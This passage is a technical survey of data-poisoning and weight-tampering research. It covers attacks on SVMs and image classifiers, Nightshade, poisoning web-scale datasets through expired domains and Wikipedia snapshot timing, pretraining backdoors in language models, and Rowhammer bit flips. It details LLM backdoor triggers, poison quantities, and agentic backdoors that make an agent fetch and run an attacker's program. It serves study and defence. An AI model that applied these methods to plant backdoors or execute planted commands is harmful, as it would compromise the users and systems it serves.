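For a disruptive attacker, poisoning is a bilevel problem, with the victim's training nested inside the attacker's search. Let D_tr be the honest training set, D_p the poison, and D_v a separate set of ordinary images that the attacker uses to measure the damage. L(D, w) is the loss on a set D of a model with weights w. The attacker's problem is then:

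choose D_p to maximise L(D_v, w*)

where w* is the w that minimises L(D_tr ∪ D_p, w)

To improve a poison image step by step, the attacker needs to know how the loss on D_v would change if the image changed a little. By the chain rule, this is

dL/dD_p = (dL/dw*) × (dw*/dD_p)

The first factor is easy to calculate, because ordinary training uses the same kind of derivative. The second factor is the change in the finished weights when the victim retrains on a slightly different image, and calculating it takes much more computation.

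Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, avoided this problem for a simpler type of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Only training examples that are on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary goes. The trained model satisfies a known set of equations, which Biggio and colleagues differentiated to get the second factor exactly, assuming that a small change in the poison doesn't change which examples lie on or inside the margin.

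Their attacker copies an ordinary example and gives it the wrong label. The attacker then moves it a small step in the direction that most increases the loss on D_v, updates the model, and repeats until further steps barely raise the loss. The researchers tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabeling one image without altering it did much less damage. The final poison images are blurred mixtures of the two digits.

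These results need some caution, because one image has an unusually large influence in a training set of 100. The effect also varied a lot between runs, and the attacker knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues say is generally unrealistic.

### How much poison a neural network tolerates

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) showed that earlier attacks did less damage as the training set grew, even when the share of poison stayed at 3%. One method that had worked on 1,000 digit images reduced a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on the full MNIST set.

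Their own attack trains a second network to produce the poison images. It alternately updates this network and a copy of the victim's network, and estimates how each change in the poison will affect the victim's weights. The poison images keep their correct labels and look much like ordinary ones, but adding 3% poison lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network from 99.13% to 98.02%. This took 75 hours of computation, compared with 2,153 hours for the earlier method.

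Wrong labels alone barely reduced accuracy. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were correctly labelled ones, the accuracy of two neural networks on MNIST fell by 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points.

It could be that attackers simply hadn't found the best poison yet, or there could be a limit on what poison can do. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found some of each. They first made a bad network by changing its weights directly, and then asked how much poison would make training arrive at those weights. Training settles where the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. If g(honest) and g(poison) are the average pulls of the two groups, and ε is the number of poison images divided by the number of honest ones, this means

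g(honest) + ε g(poison) = 0

In logistic regression, a simple classifier without hidden layers, a poison example can pull against the clean data with a strength of at most about 0.28 in the relevant direction, however extreme the example is. If the clean data pull away from the bad weights with a strength of 0.14, the attacker needs ε, the ratio of poison to clean examples, to be at least 0.14/0.28, or one poison example for every two clean ones. With less poison, no choice of images will produce exactly those weights.

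For the bad networks in their main experiments, this formula gave values of ε between about 1 and 2.5. The limit they proved for problems with many classes is lower by a factor of about 4 or 11, depending on the dataset, but the two-class formula predicted the results better. An attacker with less poison can still cause some of the accuracy loss. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, with the amount of poison given as a percentage of the honest images. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs, and the two ResNets are deeper convolutional networks.

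| Model and images | Accuracy without poison | 2022 attack, 3% poison | 2023 attack, 3% | 2023 attack, 10% | 2023 attack, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

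The earlier attacks were clearly far from the best possible, but some of the improvement on MNIST came from poison with values outside the range of the clean data, which a victim could clip. With clipping, the convolutional network's accuracy loss fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points at 3% poison, and from 20.10 to 12.50 at 10%. Lu and colleagues also note that most attacks of this kind, including theirs, assume that the attacker knows a lot about the victim's model and has its clean training data.

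Two defences tested on MNIST each reduced the accuracy lost to poisoning. One, Sever, removes the training images with the most unusual influence on the weights. It reduced the loss at 3% clipped poison from 5.87 to 4.36 points. The other trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. With 0.8% poison and 3,000 parts, it reduced the convolutional network's loss from 2.77 to 1.52 points. But it also lowered the network's accuracy without poison from 99.13% to 93.15%, a drop more than twice as large as the one the attack caused.

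### Comparing the amounts

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) roughly estimates, from earlier research on classifiers, that an attacker must poison over 5% of the training set to create a backdoor and over 20% to cause a general loss of accuracy. Gu and colleagues report that their backdoor still worked when marked images made up 10% of the digits, but don't say how much smaller that share could have been.

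The closest comparison is between the two convolutional networks on MNIST. At about 10% poison, the backdoor worked, while the best disruptive attack with clipped poison reduced the network's accuracy from 99.13% to about 87%. The comparison is unequal because Gu and colleagues' attacker chose the labels and controlled the training, while Lu and colleagues' attacker could only add images with their original labels. The percentages also have different bases, since 10% of the honest images is 9.1% of the combined set. There is no obvious point at which a network has lost enough accuracy to count as disrupted, whereas a backdoor either works on most marked images or doesn't. The 2023 attack could also have done more damage with a worse target network, but reaching that target would have taken more poison.

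A backdoor is still probably easier to add, because training on unaltered images does little to counteract it. In a simple network, the change that training makes to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel value that the weight multiplies. If a corner pixel is zero in every unaltered image, those images never change the weights attached to it, so training on the marked copies can change them without interference. This is only roughly true of convolutional filters, which apply the same weights across the whole image. But Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their digit networks that seemed dedicated to the trigger.

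A disruptive attacker has to change the network's answers on images that resemble the correctly labelled training images, which all train the network to give the right answer. Suppose 97 of 100 similar images have the label "7" and the other three have the label "1". The network minimises its loss by giving "7" a probability of 97%, so it still answers "7". This argument fails when there are as many wrong labels as right ones, so it doesn't fully explain why mislabelled images did so little harm in the 2022 experiments.

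The support vector machine was easier to disrupt partly because its boundary was flat. One poison example can tilt the whole boundary, while a neural network may be able to bend its boundary around that example and leave the rest unchanged.

### Nightshade: breaking a generator one concept at a time

Artists who don't want companies to train image generators on their work can opt out or tell web crawlers to stay away, but companies are free to ignore these requests. Shan and colleagues built Nightshade, a tool that alters an artist's pictures so that a generator trained on them learns the wrong thing.

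Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and most concepts appear in a very small share of them. In a widely used set of 600 million image-caption pairs, about 0.1% of the captions contain the word "dog". An attacker who only wants to ruin a generator's pictures of dogs has to outweigh those images and the ones for closely related words, but not the rest of the set.

The simplest method is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Between 500 and 1,000 of these were enough in Shan and colleagues' tests, but a filter that compares pictures with their captions can find most of them. Nightshade starts instead from a real photograph x of a dog, with a correct caption, and a typical picture x_a of a cat, which an existing generator has produced. It then looks for a small change r:

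choose r to minimise the distance between F(x + r) and F(x_a), while keeping r barely visible

F is the part of a generator that turns a picture into numerical features. The altered photograph still looks like a dog to a person, but its features are close to those of the cat picture. The cat pictures are all very typical, so the altered photographs push the generator in nearly the same direction. Unaltered photographs of dogs vary much more, so their effects partly cancel out.

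The researchers trained one generator from scratch on a million pairs and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pairs each. They tested 121 concepts and judged the results with an automatic classifier and 185 people. Without poison, less than 8% of pictures failed to show the requested concept. The failure rate rose to between 70% and 80% with 50 poison images, and to above 84% with 200. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of puppies and huskies, so users couldn't avoid the problem by rewording their request. The attack hardly affected unrelated concepts.

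These small numbers depend on the size of the update. A random set of 100,000 pairs would contain only about 100 captions with the word "dog", so 100 poison images would match them in number. When Shan and colleagues trained a generator from scratch, the attack needed poison images equal to about 2% of the honest images related to the concept. If the same ratio held for the set of 600 million, which has about 600,000 captions about dogs, the attack would need at least 12,000 poison images. This rough extrapolation suggests that artists would have to coordinate to affect a large generator trained from scratch.

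Poisoning many concepts damages the whole generator. The researchers used 100 poison images for each concept, then measured how well the generator's pictures matched their prompts. They also scored how good the pictures looked using FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones.

| Concepts poisoned in Stable Diffusion XL | Match with prompt (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
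|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| For comparison, random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

Poisoning 250 concepts takes 25,000 images. If the researchers added them to the usual 100,000 pairs, poisoned images made up 20% of the combined set, about the share that Shan and colleagues give for a general attack on a classifier. General disruption therefore seems to require a large share of poisoned data here too.

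Nightshade seems best described as a disruptive attack that uses steering as its method. The attacker chooses both the concept and what appears in its place, such as cats when people ask for dogs. An artist has no particular wish for that substitution, but uses it to make the poison images work together. The artist's purpose is to make unauthorised training expensive.

Shan and colleagues tested several countermeasures, with 300 poison images per concept. Removing images with an unusually high training loss caught 47% of the poison and discarded 10% of the clean images. That left 159 poison images on average, still enough for the attack to work. A filter that compares pictures with their captions also caught 47%, although it had caught 89% of the simple mismatched pairs. Replacing all the captions with automatic ones reduced the success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning software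 also described the altered dogs as dogs. Retraining on clean data repaired the damage slowly. One generator poisoned with 500 images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean images.

The researchers admit that a filter designed specifically for Nightshade might do better. But artists want to keep their pictures out of training sets, so a company that finds the altered pictures and leaves them out is doing what the artists wanted.

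### What an accuracy test can detect

A customer who tests a network on 10,000 images can measure an accuracy near 99% to within about 0.2 percentage points. The 2022 attack on the MNIST network lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, which would be clear from a comparison with an earlier, untampered version. Most of the changes in clean accuracy from the digit backdoors would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. A larger test would still contain no images with the trigger, so it would not measure the network's response to them.

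The test also needs a baseline. A company whose data was poisoned from the start may never learn that its model's 98.02% accuracy could have been 99.13%. Gu and colleagues suggest that a customer might set the minimum accuracy from a simpler model trained in-house or from a contract. A model damaged by this disruptive attack would still pass if the minimum were 97%.

Still, stronger attacks on accuracy would fail such a test. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives this as the main reason researchers have mostly designed these attacks for victims who train their own models rather than receive a finished one. It also mentions poisoning that makes a model less fair, slows it down or increases its energy use, which can pass the test because it preserves accuracy.

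Gu and colleagues found the trigger neurons by comparing marked and unmarked images, which a customer who doesn't know the trigger can't do. A customer who suspected a single bright pixel could try all 784 positions on 100 digits with only 78,400 predictions and check whether any position changes most of the answers. There are far too many possible stickers to try one by one, so the customer would have to search for patterns that change the network's answers, and might also find some that work on an honestly trained network. Even the yellow square lowered the honestly trained US network's accuracy from 90% to 82%.

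A company that trains its own network can also inspect the data, where marked images with wrong labels may stand out. The customer in *BadNets* can't do this, because the trainer adds the marked copies and returns only the weights.

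## Web text used to train language models: four attack goals compared

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a very large collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. A company then trains the model on a much smaller set of example conversations to turn it into a chatbot. Companies usually check those conversations closely, but pretraining takes far more text than anyone could read, so companies collect most of it from the web.

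An outsider can contribute to the training data by publishing text online. The text is included only if a crawler visits the page while the text is up, and if the text passes the filters developers use to remove duplicates and low-quality pages.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for an attacker to be fairly sure that planted material ends up in a dataset. One works on collections of captioned images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, their publishers often release only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. By then some of the domain names have expired, and an attacker can buy them and put different images at the old addresses.

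In 2023, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains and logged the requests to them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave a particular image the label they had chosen.

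The other method works on Wikipedia, which doesn't allow developers to crawl its live pages and offers them regular snapshots instead. To make a snapshot, software goes through the English articles in order of ID number, which takes nearly a day. The order and speed hardly change between snapshots, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when the software would reach an article. An attacker can make a harmful edit just before then, and the snapshot will keep it even if editors undo it within hours.

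A snapshot is most likely to include a harmful edit made just before it is taken, because an earlier edit may be removed first. Using 18 months of editing history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with the best timing could get harmful edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers didn't edit any articles, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker below these figures.

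How much of the training data this amounts to varies between training sets. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, note that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, and calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of that data through Wikipedia alone. But Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. At that share, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.004% of the documents. The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because a share of documents can differ a lot from a share of tokens. Graf and colleagues looked instead at content that outsiders can add to other people's web pages, and concluded that it can reach the training data too.

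Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison them. The only suspicious case was a domain trader who showed advertisements in place of the images. The researchers suggested that publishers of image datasets include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Six of the datasets they studied now do this. Checking the hashes protects against swapped images but also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly.

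Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order when it makes a snapshot, or hold each snapshot for a day so that it can include editors' corrections. Neither measure helps much with a general web crawl, where no trusted earlier copy exists and nobody is responsible for correcting the pages.

### Four goals in one experiment

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker had poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, and tested what the attacker could achieve. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million were poisoned and scattered at random. The attacker knew nothing about the model's design and had no influence on later training.

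Most of the poisoned documents looked like transcripts of chats between a user and an assistant. The researchers used the chat formats of five existing chatbots, all different from the format of their own chatbot. They trained separate models for each of the four attack goals.

| Goal | Trigger? | What the assistant does in the poisoned chats | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
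| Denial of service | Yes | Replies with random characters | Share of replies that are gibberish |
| Prompt extraction | Yes | Repeats the text it has been given | Share of the prompt that leaks |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | Gives a harmful answer | Share of replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe |
| Belief manipulation | No | Prefers one product, or states a false fact | Whether the model finds the planted answer more likely than the alternative |

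These goals correspond to NIST's four attacker objectives. Denial of service is an availability breakdown, prompt extraction is a privacy compromise, compliance is a form of misuse enablement, and belief manipulation is an integrity violation. The attacks differ only in purpose, since the attacker has the same access to the same part of the pipeline each time.

After pretraining, every model went through two more stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate example conversations. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Both stages used clean data intended to make the model helpful and safe.

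### What survived the later training

The denial-of-service attack survived best. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, was above 100. That means, roughly, that a separate judge model gave the average token a probability below 1%. The poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, but no more than unpoisoned models did when the trigger was absent.

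This was also the only attack the researchers tried with less poison. Poisoning 0.01% of the training data worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and poisoning 0.001%, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect after SFT and DPO.

The prompt-extraction experiment compared the poisoned models with clean models attacked using a handwritten request for the prompt. The backdoor leaked slightly less than the handwritten request in the smallest model, but more in models with over a billion parameters. Its advantage grew when the attacker could try several times and keep the best result.

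Belief manipulation also survived. The researchers chose 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller, and always planted the wrong answer for the facts. The poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers on questions they hadn't seen in training. But the test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it doesn't show how often a user would read the planted one.

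The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests had no lasting measurable effect on compliance. The safety classifier's ratings did not differ consistently between poisoned and clean models. The trigger still often made the poisoned models produce incoherent text, so the attack disrupted them instead of making them give dangerous advice.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of OLMo's full pretraining, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated response. Another possible reason is that the safety training included refusals of harmful requests, which work directly against the planted behaviour, while ordinary conversations contain nothing about random characters after a trigger. The unequal measurements may also have contributed, because any nonsense counts as a successful denial of service, but a harmful answer has to make enough sense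 for a classifier to recognise it.

The easiest attack to plant uses random characters. It may also be the easiest to filter out, because a filter that removes text with very high perplexity could catch it. The documents used for prompt extraction and belief manipulation are ordinary English, and Zhang and colleagues think they would get past most filters.

### 250 documents

All the models in that experiment had the same amount of training text, but developers normally train larger models on more. A common guideline, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker always has to poison 0.1% of the data, they need much more poisoned text to attack a larger model.

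Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on the amount of text the guideline recommends, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

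Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of ordinary text with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They considered the attack successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

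Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, continued its pretraining with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, and again found that success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. This is useful evidence because the attack succeeded only if the model switched to German, whereas any gibberish counted as success in the earlier test.

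The same pattern appeared when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chatbot model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. To keep the success rate the same as n grows, the attacker has to keep 0.86^β × log n the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises log₁₀ n from 3 to 5, so 0.86^β must fall to three-fifths of what it was. Since log 0.6 / log 0.86 ≈ 3.4, three or four more poisoned examples are enough for a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the results about as well.

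The figure of 250 documents is for planting a behaviour during pretraining, and the researchers did not test whether the gibberish trigger would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German trigger. Training on German questions with English answers weakened it much more. At least 100 such examples reduced the success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers had poisoned during fine-tuning, and almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This was a severe test, since the examples directly contradicted the trigger's intended effect.

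As a rough comparison, Zhang and colleagues' denial-of-service attack survived SFT and DPO with a million tokens, a little over twice as many as the 250 documents contain. It therefore seems possible that a few hundred or a few thousand documents could affect a released chatbot in this simple way. Souly and colleagues warn that more complicated behaviour may need more poison.

### The number of documents or their share

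The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 contain 420,000. The table compares this fixed number of documents with the number of the same length that an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the training data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
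| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If an attack's success depends on the number of malicious documents rather than their share of the training data, the attacker needs no more of them for a larger model. They may even be easier to place, because developers of larger models collect text from more of the web. If the share mattered instead, larger models would be safer, because the attacker would have to publish over 20 times as much for the largest model as for the smallest. In a training set of a trillion tokens, 250 documents would be about 0.00004% of the data. Nobody has shown that 250 would still be enough at that scale, but nothing in the results up to 13 billion parameters suggests a point where they would stop working.

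As with image backdoors, the likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general doesn't have this advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on randomly corrupted text with no trigger and measured how much less well they predicted clean text. If ε is the share of poison and Δ the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, their results approximately follow

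Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. A small share of poison moves the finished parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The parameters started at the point where the loss on clean text was lowest, and near a minimum the loss rises with the square of the distance. In the actual runs, a was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues prove that a sufficiently smooth model of training can't produce this, and propose that rare but informative examples are responsible.

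The damage in this formula depends on the corrupted share of the data, ε, whatever the exact value of a. If the dataset grows 20 times while the attacker's documents stay the same, ε falls by a factor of 20. With the same C, the damage then falls by a factor of 20 if a is 1 and 400 if a is 2. The corruption was random, and a more skilled attacker could presumably do more harm with the same amount. But the contrast fits the results for images, where a general loss of accuracy also took much more poison than a backdoor.

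The share of poisoned data can matter for steering attacks as well. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a fine-tuning attack on Gemma 3, measured by how often the model mentioned Catholicism. It found 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 as effective as 4,000 among 10,000, and contrasts this with the findings of Souly and colleagues. Poison made up 40% of the data in both cases, far more than in the pretraining experiments, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They do show that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs isn't always constant.

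### A trigger that causes failure

Souly and colleagues' main attack combines the two purposes. In the notation used earlier, T is the set of texts that contain the trigger, and the chosen output t is gibberish. Like the steering attacker, this attacker aims to make Hit as high as possible while leaving Err on ordinary text almost unchanged. But the chosen behaviour is failure, so a user who runs into it has a chatbot that doesn't work.

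This is probably best called a disruptive attack that uses a steering method, like the one that made the traffic sign model give random wrong labels to signs with a sticker. The method limits the harm because nothing happens until the trigger appears. An attacker who types the trigger into their own conversation disrupts only themselves. To affect other people, they must get it into something the model reads while serving those people, such as a web page.

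Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers might want to do this. A publisher could put the trigger on its own pages, and a chatbot that retrieved one of them would fail to produce a usable answer. Like the artists who use Nightshade, the publisher would be trying to stop a company from using material without permission. The chatbot could otherwise work normally.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish for these experiments because they could measure it during pretraining. A trigger for harmful answers is much harder to study at that stage, since a model that hasn't had safety training may give harmful answers anyway. Their choice therefore doesn't mean that real attackers would prefer gibberish.

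### False medical information

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Alber and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on text containing planted medical misinformation were more likely to repeat medical errors.

Medical models are also often adapted from the same original model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that pretraining is expensive, so researchers share pretrained models and adapt them for tasks such as summarising doctors' notes. If someone poisoned the original model's training data, the people who adapt the model may never see that data.

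Planting a false medical claim is steering if the attacker wants people to believe that claim, for instance to sell a treatment. Planting many unrelated falsehoods so that doctors stop trusting the model is closer to disruption. The training data could look much the same in both cases.

It's unclear whether a fixed number of documents would be enough here. The trigger in the gibberish experiments had almost no competition from clean text, but a false claim about a common drug competes with all the accurate text about that drug in the training data. Nightshade's results suggest that the number needed depends mainly on the amount of clean material on the same subject. If so, false claims about rare diseases would be much easier to plant than false claims about common ones, and a larger dataset would offer some protection if it contained more accurate text on the subject. Zhang and colleagues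 tested belief manipulation with only one dataset size, so their results can't settle this.

### Planting a command in an agent

Both Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues tested what models write. A backdoor can do more direct harm in an agent, where a language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change what the attack does at any time, even after the model is in use, by replacing that program.

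The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. They then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. All the later training used clean data.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the computers of a company the attacker wants to target. The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the harmful command. The table gives the results after all training.

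| Model size (parameters) | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Every model was trained on the same amount of data, so the larger models really were easier to poison in this experiment. On requests without a trigger, they almost never produced the command, and they scored as well as clean models on standard tests.

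These results come from documents that state the rule as if it were a fact, for example in a note about a software update. When Hu and colleagues used chat transcripts instead, as Zhang and colleagues had done, the success rate in the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2% for the file path and from 10.5% to zero for the rare string. They attribute the drop to later training, which in their view easily replaces a habit of responding in a certain way but not information the model has learned as fact. The earlier attempt to plant compliance with harmful requests may have failed partly because of how the documents presented it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

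Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string on the largest model with less poison. In single runs, the success rate fell from 20% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01%, and was 1.4% with 0.0005%. The smallest share was 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but making a model run a particular command after several stages of clean training seems to need much more poison than making it produce nonsense straight after pretraining.

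A success rate of 1.4% over 32 attempts could still matter for an agent that many people use, since the attacker needs the command to run only once on a valuable machine. Hu and colleagues think filtering the training data is unlikely to catch every poisoned document. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and limiting what it can do without a person's approval.

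## The stored model: changed bits and tampered model files

Poisoned data can only affect a model through training, but an attacker who can reach the finished weights can change them directly, either in the memory of the computer running the model or in the model file before somebody downloads it. Planting a backdoor took less poisoned data than causing a general loss of accuracy, but with stored weights, ruining the model is easier than planting a backdoor.

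### How much one bit can change a weight

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Full-precision models use 32 bits per weight, in a format that works like scientific notation with powers of two. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent, and the other 23 give the mantissa, a fraction between 0 and 1. The value of the weight is

v = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

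Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) use 0.75 as an example in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent is 126 and its mantissa is 0.5, so v = 2^(−1) × 1.5 = 0.75. The table shows the new value after a single bit flips.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.75000006 |
| Second-highest mantissa bit | 0.875 |
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
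| Highest exponent bit | about 2.55 × 10^38 |

Flipping a mantissa bit changes a weight by at most half its value. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4, 16 and so on, up to 2^128 for the highest bit. Most weights are between −1 and 1, where the highest exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit nearly always makes the weight enormous. When a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, a weight that large makes the others negligible.

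Many companies make their models smaller and faster by quantising them, which usually means storing each weight as an 8-bit whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplying it by a fixed step size. Flipping the highest bit changes a weight by 128 steps. In most of the experiments below, the largest weight in a layer is 127 steps, so a flip can't change any weight by much more than the size of the largest one. This makes quantised models much harder to damage by accident.

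### How repeated reading flips bits

A computer's main memory holds each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. If a program reads the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes, an effect called Rowhammer. The program never writes to the neighbouring row, so the usual rules that stop one program from overwriting another's data don't prevent Rowhammer.

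*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found that, on one graphics card, a memory row had to be activated at least 12,300 times within a refresh period before a nearby bit flipped. Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and Li and colleagues found 22,918 of these weak cells on two desktop computers. A given cell usually flips in only one direction. An attacker can therefore flip a bit of a model only if the bit ends up in a weak cell and holds the value that the cell can flip.

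### Ruining a model with a few flips

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, looked for the smallest number of bit flips that would make a quantised image classifier useless. Their method estimates how much each bit affects the loss, tries flipping the most promising bit in each layer, keeps the flip that increases the loss most, and repeats. The attacker needs the model's weights and 128 or 256 sample images, but not the training data.

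The attacked networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits that store ResNet-18's weights reduced its accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%, about the same as guessing. The attack took only 11 flips on the larger ResNet-50 and 17 on AlexNet, an older network. It depended on choosing the right bits, because flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

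The location of the flipped bits in the network also matters. In a test on VGG-16 with ten classes of image, 20 flips in the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as chance, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 84.6%. Rakin and colleagues explain that an error in an early layer grows as it passes through the later ones. They add that this explanation may be too simple for other designs, since the most harmful bits in ResNets were spread more evenly.

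These experiments simulated the flips. A real attacker would have to flip each bit in physical memory, and some of the chosen bits might never be stored in a weak cell. *DeepHammer* (2020) skipped any bit that could not be flipped in the victim's memory and moved on to the next most harmful one.

An attacker doesn't need to search for which bits to flip in a full-precision model. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to stop ResNet-18 from working. GPUHammer then did much the same on real hardware, using models with 16-bit weights on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud companies also rent out. In those models, flipping the highest exponent bit usually multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655.

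The researchers tested each of four sections of the card's memory for roughly 30 hours and found eight bits that would flip. They tried four of these on five ImageNet models. Two of the four lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping either one reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%. In the worst case, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 0.02%. The other two lined up with mantissa bits and lowered the average by 0.02 percentage points. The attack was the same each time except for the position of the flipped bit within the weight.

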